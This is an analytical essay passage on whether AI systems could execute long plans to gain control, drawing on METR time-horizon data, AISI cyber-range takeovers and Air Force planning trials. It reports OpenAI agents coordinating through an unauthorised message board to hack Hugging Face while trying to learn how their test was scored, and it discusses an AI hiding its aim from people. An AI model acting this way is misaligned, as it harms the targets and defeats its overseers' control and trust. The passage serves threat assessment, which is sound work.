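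A handover of control by people could make an AI's plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose gaining control took ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If people carried out seven of them for reasons of their own, the AI would have to get only three right, and its chance of success would rise from 35% to 73% without any better planning. The remaining steps would also be easier in one respect, because nobody would be trying to stop them.

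An AI that had gained power would still have to work through people to use it. Putin held office legally and commanded a large army, but his orders still went through subordinates who misled him. An AI that ran a power grid could open and close switches by itself, but it would rely on engineers to repair the lines and report accurately, and on mines and factories for parts. It would stop depending on people only if machines also did the physical work, and people would first have to build many of those machines.

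## How well do AI systems carry out long tasks now?

An AI system might forget less than a general and misread fewer messages but still fail to finish a long task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents (systems that act on a computer by themselves) often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with performing a single one. Agents have since improved quickly, mostly on software tasks, where a program can check the result.

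### Time horizons

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on most of its tasks, and runs each AI system six times on every task. It gives horizons for 50% and 80% success, and the 80% horizon is shorter. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a horizon is usually longer than the time the system spends working.

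The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports them as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025. The difference matters because the chances of success at each step of a long task multiply. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each system's results, and drawing the same kind of curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a rough idea of how short a step must be for GPT-5 to succeed at it more often.

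| Success per step | Length of step in human time | Chance that ten such steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 0.1% |
| 80% | 25 min | 11% |
| 95% (extrapolated) | About 4 min | 60% |
| 99% (extrapolated) | About 30 seconds | 90% |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The last two rows may also make GPT-5 look better than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If so, cutting a 25-minute step into short pieces would hardly make AI more reliable on each piece.

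The table doesn't account for AI systems correcting their own mistakes. GPT-5 completed 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. A task of 2 hours 17 minutes is about five and a half times as long, so if errors simply accumulated, GPT-5 would have completed it 0.8^5.5, or 29%, of the time, but it managed 50%. It may have noticed and corrected some of its mistakes, or its failures may have been concentrated in certain tasks. METR has evidence for the second explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

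Retrying helps less when an agent's failures are bunched in particular tasks. Suppose a plan has ten steps of this length, and the agent can try each one five times and can tell when it has failed. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the plan works 73% of the time. If each step is instead equally likely to be one the agent always completes, one it never completes or one it completes half the time, the plan works about 1.5% of the time. An agent that knew beforehand which steps it could not do might find a way round them or get someone else to do them, so knowing its own weaknesses would help it more than retrying.

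### From hours to a working week

Newer systems manage much longer tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, nearly ten times GPT-5's.

On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new set of tasks, some of them far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

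The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The November update also covered work that needs judgement, and there the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but is harder where success is vague or slow to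 appear. The results of many of a commander's decisions are slow to appear. Kluck's turn towards the Ourcq, for example, still looked right to him the day before the retreat.

Consistency also lags behind average skill. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model got 62.5% of the questions on one spreadsheet analysis test right in all five attempts and the rest wrong at least once.

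### Research work inside AI companies

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research work, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied with the work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

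These are large gains for seven months, but they imply that agents succeed half the time on tasks of no more than about two to four hours, compared with METR's figure of a working week. Naam finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability, which he estimates agents reach on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These are 41 and 33 times shorter than the METR trend would suggest.

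Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the problem, and Naam says somebody who knows the project well could be up to ten times faster. He also had to estimate the METR horizons of recent models from their scores on a general index of ability, and he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests. A tenfold difference in human speed would still leave a gap of three to four times. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when somebody judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

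According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months up to OpenAI's September figures. An AI working against people could not openly ask them for help recovering when it got stuck.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has come closer to testing a whole plan. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", that a model must take over in 32 steps, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives May results for a newer version of the model, which also solved a second network,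 "Cooling Tower", where the first version had got stuck.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would be the 32nd root of the success rate for the whole attack:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3% and 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

| Mythos Preview | April version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Implied success per step | 96.3% | 98.4% |
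| Complete attacks on "Cooling Tower" | None | 3 of 10 |

On this calculation, cutting failures from 3.7% to 1.6% of steps doubled the number of complete attacks, from three in ten attempts to six. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the rise. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%.

The steps were probably not equally hard, and results from two models suggest that the hardest came late in the attack. If the steps had been equally hard, the April version should have averaged about 18 steps per attempt, but it averaged 22. Its seven failed attempts should have averaged about 12 steps, but they averaged about 18. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which should have meant about two complete attacks in ten, but it completed none.

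The steps were not independent either, because the model could try again when something failed. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and the results were still improving at that limit. The 98.4% is therefore the chance of eventually completing a step, often after failed tries. In effect the model had a lot of slack, because it could use more computing power to recover from failures.

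Those repairs also carried no risk, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. On the road to Arnhem, by contrast, each delay used up hours that Frost's men did not have. If a defender had a 3% chance of catching the attacker at each step, an attacker that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed about 23% of the time. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building networks with active monitoring and a response to intrusions.

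### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board.

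OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But according to the report's counts, given in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages within a week, nearly 60 per agent, and 700 of them took part in the attack. By contrast, in September 1914 Moltke went two days without hearing from either of the armies on his right wing.

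The incident is good evidence that AI agents can work together on a long task without anyone organising them. It is weaker evidence that copies of a system would all act together, since about 500 agents on the same board did not join in. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated its scores, a narrow goal that did not require them to keep a secret for long or hold on to anything they had gained. Within seven weeks, outside investigators had published an account of what the agents did.

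### Plans for air operations

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which AI software from several companies competed with human staff at military planning. In the second, people produced three plans for an air strike in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

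Not all of those ten would have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the experiments, described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. Only an expert would notice such an error, which makes it harder to catch than an absurd one. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the tools could still propose nonsensical options. The U.S. Air Force said that the tools were as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

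The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the third experiment, in which American, Canadian and British personnel and six companies' tools made harder plans, such as how to protect a disabled ship or trace an unexplained signal. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

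Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, put them under time pressure, and handed them about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, much of which they forgot. The company with the best tool had reworked all the data beforehand so that its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use.

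Producing possible plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making a plan that units can carry out. If a tool did each step correctly 97% of the time and nobody checked its work, about two plans in three would be sound. In the experiment, the plans were rated without anyone flying them. Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum might have scored well on such a test, at least if the judges did not check whether the extra corps it required were available.

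The speed may still matter in a real campaign. A staff that could produce ten options in eight seconds could replan after every setback, which Guderian's staff had no time to do at Sedan. It would still need to learn of each setback in time and have somebody who could spot an option that relied on the wrong sensor.

### Months of work against an opponent

The longest of these tests covers about a week of human work. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 14 working weeks, the longest German forecast for Barbarossa, in about 14 months. Fithian's result is a reason to distrust this projection, because some doublings of task length can be harder to achieve than others.

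The comparison also fails because a time horizon counts one person's work on a problem that stays the same. METR does not treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. Much of the work in a campaign, such as loading trains and laying wire, can be divided in the same way. Coordinating the whole campaign for months is a single long task, and the problem changes as an opposing commander, such as Joffre or Model, responds.

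None of the published tests includes an opponent who studies what the AI is doing and changes plans over weeks or months, or requires the AI to keep people helping it while hiding its aim from them. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and researchers could not repeat it under the same conditions because the participants would remember the previous attempt.
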